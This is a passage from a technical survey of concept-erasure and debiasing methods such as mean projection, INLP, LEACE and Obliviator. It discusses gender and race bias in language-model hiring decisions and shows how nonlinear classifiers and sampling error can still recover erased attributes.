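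The test also avoids the conflict that He and colleagues describe. Each CV appears with every kind of name, so qualifications and gender are unrelated, and β is zero. The researchers derived their directions in a similar way, from artificial scenarios that differ in the person's race and gender, so the directions should contain few differences in qualifications. Among real applicants, experience and education may be associated with gender, so the difference between the average man and the average woman could reflect qualifications as well as gender.

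An experiment with a race direction hints at this problem. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026), a vector computed from pairs of texts that differed in race reduced bias on one prediction task and carried over to another. It failed on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, and the paper's possible explanation is that other features there correlate strongly with race.

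Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, edited many more dimensions. They searched for a subspace in which swapping two applicants' values would change the decision as swapping their names would, rather than computing a mean difference. The best subspaces had 500 of 2,048 dimensions in Gemma 2B and 1,000 of 3,072 in LLaMA 3.2 3B. Averaging the values in this subspace across applicants reduced Gemma's racial bias by 37% to 57%. The subspace for university admissions also helped with hiring, but it could fail when the prompt format changed. The models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison with Karvonen and Marks, but removing more dimensions does not guarantee a fairer result.

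Other researchers add a mean difference to the activations to find out whether a model can use it. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied mortgage decisions by models that approved Black and White applicants at similar rates. Adding the mean difference between the two groups at a middle layer of Gemma-3 reversed nearly all decisions in one direction, but few in the other. They multiplied the difference by 5 to 40, which made it far larger than the change that a different name produces. The result therefore shows that the model can respond to this difference, but not that it normally does.

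Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, used a direction from novice to expert instead of one for gender or race. Adding it raised Gemma-2-2B's hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%. Such a direction is useful for detecting bias in how a model represents competence, but removing it would also remove information an employer needs.

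Projection along a mean difference works the same way whichever group a model favours. This is useful because current models often favour women, contrary to the older stereotype. Of the thirteen models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured men, by 1.9 percentage points, while Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 points. Instruction tuning may contribute to the advantage for women. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compared candidates in 177 occupations and found that this estimated advantage was more than five times as large in instruction-tuned models as in models without that training.

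Removing applicants' names is a simpler alternative to editing activations. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models favoured women when they rated Japanese CVs. Telling the models to ignore gender did not reduce the bias in any of them, but leaving out the name removed nearly all of it. A CV without a name can still contain clues to race, though. Karvonen and Marks also tested anonymous CVs that mentioned membership of an alumni group, and the models favoured applicants from historically Black institutions such as Howard University over those from Georgetown or Emory. Their edit greatly reduced this bias too, although they had computed the race direction from a dataset that did not involve these colleges.

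## What nonlinear classifiers and new data still reveal

Mean projection makes the group means equal, but a nonlinear classifier may still recover the protected attribute. The attribute may also be recoverable from new data, because the means are exactly equal only in the data used to compute the projection.

### Groups with the same mean but a different spread

Suppose two coordinates are left after projection. The female-leaning words fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, and equally many male-leaning words lie evenly along a circle of radius 2. Both means are at the origin, so MP has nothing more to remove. The best straight line classifies only about 67% of the words correctly, because it can cut off only about a third of the circle without cutting far into the disc. A circular boundary of radius 1.5 separates the groups perfectly.

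A small neural network can draw a similar boundary. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero, a function called ReLU. The final layer adds the units' outputs. Two units with weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0) together give the absolute value of the first coordinate, and two more do the same for the second. The sum of the two absolute values is at most 1.41 in the disc and at least 2 on the circle, so four hidden units and a cut-off at 1.7 are enough to separate the two.

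In many dimensions, much smaller differences in spread can reveal the attribute. Suppose both groups are normally distributed with the same mean and uncorrelated coordinates, but every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 1.1 in the other. With two coordinates, the best curved boundary is right 53.5% of the time. With 300 coordinates, it is right 88% of the time, because an embedding's squared length adds up 300 small differences. The best linear classifier is right about 51% of the time in both cases.

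Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested a network with one hidden ReLU layer on the GloVe words. It recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy after one mean projection, compared with the 85.0% that Ravfogel and colleagues reported after 35 rounds of INLP. Chance is 50%, so most of the gender information remained in both cases. The 3.4-point difference is larger than one would expect from a random choice of 4,500 test words. But neither paper reports how much the accuracy varies between training runs, so this is only weak evidence that MP hides gender better from networks.

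The 81.6% is better read as a lower limit on what remains after MP, because another classifier may recover more. *Shielded Representations* used an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which draws curved boundaries by comparing each word with training examples. The SVM reached 92.5% on similar GloVe data after R-LACE, which has the same goal as MP when there are two groups.

### What the predictions of a later classifier can leak

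Developers often remove gender from embeddings to train another linear classifier on them, for example to detect whether a text is positive or negative. They hope its predictions will then contain no information about gender. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the predictions contain none if the classifier has two classes and certain assumptions hold, but that they can contain some if it has more classes. Their results concern log-linear models, such as logistic regression, which are linear classifiers that turn scores into probabilities.

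The two-class result holds because someone who sees only yes-or-no predictions has three strategies: guess "female" for yes and "male" for no, do the reverse, or ignore the predictions. Each strategy amounts to a linear rule applied to the original embedding, so if no linear rule predicts gender from the embeddings, no strategy based on the predictions can either.

This argument requires guarding against rules with a hard cut-off, so the theorem assumes classifiers that output only two probabilities, such as 0.9 and 0.1. The earlier example with one outlier shows that equal means don't guarantee such guarding. After MP, the two-class result therefore applies only if linear accuracy is also close to chance.

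The predictions of a four-class linear classifier can reveal a word's gender even when both genders have the same mean. Suppose the female-leaning words form two equal clusters at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the male-leaning words form two at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so both means are zero. A classifier with the weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) gives a word at (1, 1) the scores 2, 0, −2 and 0, and so predicts the first class. Each class corresponds to one quadrant, so the prediction always identifies the word's quadrant. A second linear classifier can represent the predicted class as four numbers, a one and three zeros, and identify gender correctly every time by giving positive weights to the first and third.

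The four scores are weighted sums of the coordinates, so they don't make gender any easier for a linear classifier to predict. Choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step that puts existing information about gender into a form a linear classifier can use. Ravfogel and colleagues generalise the example to any data that hyperplanes can divide into single-gender regions. For such data, there is always a multiclass log-linear model whose predictions reveal gender almost perfectly.

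They tested this on BERT embeddings of biographies, after R-LACE had reduced log-linear models' accuracy at predicting gender to within two percentage points of the majority baseline. They trained two classifiers in sequence, optimizing the first one's labels only to help the second recover gender. When the first used four to eight labels, the second recovered almost all the information about gender.

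However, these labels had nothing to do with occupation. In a separate test with 15 pairs of occupations, the predictions of ordinary occupation classifiers leaked much less than labels chosen to reveal gender. The experiment with the chosen labels therefore shows how much a multiclass classifier can leak, but provides little evidence of how much it normally leaks. It also refutes an earlier argument that the final layer of a language model can't recover guarded information because the layer is linear. That layer scores thousands of possible words, and choosing among them is a multiclass decision.

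### The error in the estimated means

MP makes the two groups' means equal in the sample used to compute the projection, but the means in the full population of words or people usually still differ slightly. The size of this difference is easy to calculate if both groups have the identity matrix as their covariance, meaning that every coordinate has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated.

1. The average of n₁ embeddings misses the true mean by a random error with a variance of 1/n₁ on each coordinate. The estimated mean difference is therefore δ + ξ, where the error ξ has a variance of 1/n₁ + 1/n₀ on each coordinate.
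2. Projecting along the estimate sends δ + ξ to zero. What remains of the true difference δ is therefore the projection of −ξ.
3. If δ is much longer than ξ, the projection removes a direction that is almost unrelated to the error. The other d − 1 coordinates of ξ survive, and their expected squared length is (d − 1)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), or about d(1/n₁ + 1/n₀).

He and colleagues derive the same result for LEACE, after rescaling the embeddings so that the covariance is approximately the identity. When δ is long, the leftover difference does not depend on its length. For a weak attribute, the formula can overestimate the leftover difference, because a projection never increases the original difference.

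For two normally distributed groups of equal size whose means are a distance D apart, the best possible accuracy is Φ(D/2), where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. With 300 dimensions and 7,500 words per group, D² is 300 × 2/7,500 = 0.08, and the best accuracy is about 56%. With 768 dimensions and 500 examples per group, D² is 3.07 and the best accuracy is about 81%. Keeping the best accuracy below 51% in 300 dimensions would require about 240,000 words per group, more than the entire 150,000-word vocabulary in the GloVe experiments.

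An attacker needs a great deal of new labelled data to reach these figures. The embeddings used to compute the projection don't help, because a classifier trained on them learns zero weights. With N new examples per group, the attacker can estimate the leftover difference, but this estimate also has an error. If the projection was computed from n examples per group, a classifier based on the new estimate has an accuracy of about Φ((D/2)√(N/(N + n))).

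| New examples per group | 300 dimensions, n = 7,500 | 768 dimensions, n = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of n | 51.7% | 60.4% |
| The same as n | 54.0% | 73.2% |
| Ten times n | 55.4% | 79.8% |
| Unlimited | 55.6% | 81.0% |

The SVM's accuracy was 50.6% on the GloVe test words, which were new to it. But if it was trained on the same words used to compute the projection, it had no mean difference to learn from and would score close to chance however large the leftover difference was. Testing for this error requires one set of words to compute the projection, a second to train the classifier and a third to measure its accuracy.

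He and colleagues separated their data in this way when they tested LEACE on face photographs. A linear classifier trained and tested on the data used to compute the edit had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for every pair of attributes. Linear classifiers trained on the erased embeddings of other photographs and tested on new people had average AUROCs between 0.538 and 0.554 for the four image models. Each edit used roughly 93,000 photographs, and for an attribute found in a fifth of them, the formula allows an AUROC of up to about 0.56. Sampling error could therefore explain these averages, but not those of neural networks on the same embeddings, which were between 0.863 and 0.903.

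The size of the smaller group matters most, because 1/n₁ + 1/n₀ is always larger than 1 divided by that group's size. In the chest radiographs, only about 100 of the images used to compute each edit showed a tube but no collapsed lung. With 768 dimensions, the formula gives a best possible AUROC of about 0.98 for detecting tubes in new patients without a collapsed lung, even after an edit that targets exactly this difference. A linear attacker with little training data scored 0.651, compared with 0.502 when the researchers computed the edit from the released embeddings. Computing the edit this way works for a fixed collection of labelled embeddings, but not for patients or applicants who arrive later.

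### Methods that target more than the means

More data reduces sampling error, but differences in spread or shape remain detectable. Several methods try to remove these differences as well. Kernel methods add nonlinear features, such as products of coordinates, and then apply a linear method to the enlarged set. In the disc and circle example, squared length would be a useful feature because its average differs between the groups.

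Protection in one set of features may not carry over to another. Two groups can have the same average squared length and still differ in the average of its square. In *Shielded Representations*, kernelised concept erasure, a nonlinear version of R-LACE, performed worse than the linear methods against the SVM with an RBF kernel. The table shows how accurately newly trained classifiers recovered gender from GloVe, averaged over five runs:

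| Method | Linear SVM | SVM with RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| INLP | 55.0% | 94.4% |
| R-LACE | 53.8% | 92.5% |
| Kernelised concept erasure | 60.0% | 96.2% |
| Gradient-based projection | 56.6% | 69.9% |

The last method, iterative gradient-based projection, is the one that *Shielded Representations* introduced. It trains a neural network to predict gender and moves each embedding x to

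x − f(x)∇f / |∇f|²,

where f(x) is the network's score, which is zero on its boundary, and ∇f is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. This moves the embedding approximately onto the boundary, where the network can't tell which group it belongs to. For a linear classifier with no constant term, the formula is the same as one step of INLP. For a curved boundary, each embedding moves in its own direction. If f is the squared distance from the origin minus 2.25, a word at distance 1 moves out to 1.63 and a word at distance 2 moves in to 1.56. The method then trains a new network and repeats the step.

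The protection transferred fairly well to the SVM, a different kind of classifier from the networks that guided the edits. The edits lowered the SimLex correlation with human judgements of similarity from 0.400 to 0.387, about as much as the linear methods did. But the SVM's accuracy of 69.9% is still far above chance, and the method doesn't guarantee that another classifier won't do better.

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) aim to make the embedding statistically independent of the attribute, which would prevent any classifier from recovering the attribute. MP reduces the covariance between each coordinate and the label to zero. Obliviator extends this to a very large family of nonlinear functions of the embedding, using the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC sums the squared strengths of the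 associations between these functions and the attribute. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the embedding and the attribute are independent.

No formula gives the best edit under this criterion, so Obliviator trains a series of encoders, networks that turn each embedding into a new vector. Each encoder lowers dependence on the attribute and is trained to preserve dependence on the task and on the original embedding. A step between encoders makes the task information easier to read without doing the same for the attribute. In Akbari and colleagues' experiments, task performance was better than with earlier methods at every level of erasure, although stronger erasure still reduced it. The reduction was smaller for embeddings from more capable language models.

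Obliviator's output may have a different number of dimensions from its input, a practical drawback that Avitan and colleagues point out. A new classifier can be trained on such vectors, but an existing model can't use them in place of its own embeddings. Cui, Wang and Ning (2026), in *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters*, faced the same constraint with language models that recommend products. They add cosines of random weighted sums to each embedding as extra features and run INLP on the enlarged vector. Later layers need a vector of the original length, so Cui and colleagues then extract the part of the projection that acts on the original coordinates. But that part is a linear map, and no linear map can hide the difference between the disc and the circle without mapping every word to zero.

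Other recent methods differ mainly in how much they change the embeddings. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* learns a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match as closely as possible. It avoids nonlinear edits because they may damage unrelated information, and calls nonlinear erasure "largely an open problem".

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) instead trains an encoder whose output should be independent of the attribute, and a decoder that reconstructs the embedding from this output and the attribute's value. The paper derives guarantees against nonlinear classifiers from both independence and accurate reconstruction. The decoder can also produce a version of an embedding with a different attribute value, such as the other gender. These guarantees are much stronger than equal means, but they depend on how closely training achieves independence, whereas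 MP makes the sample means equal with a single subtraction.
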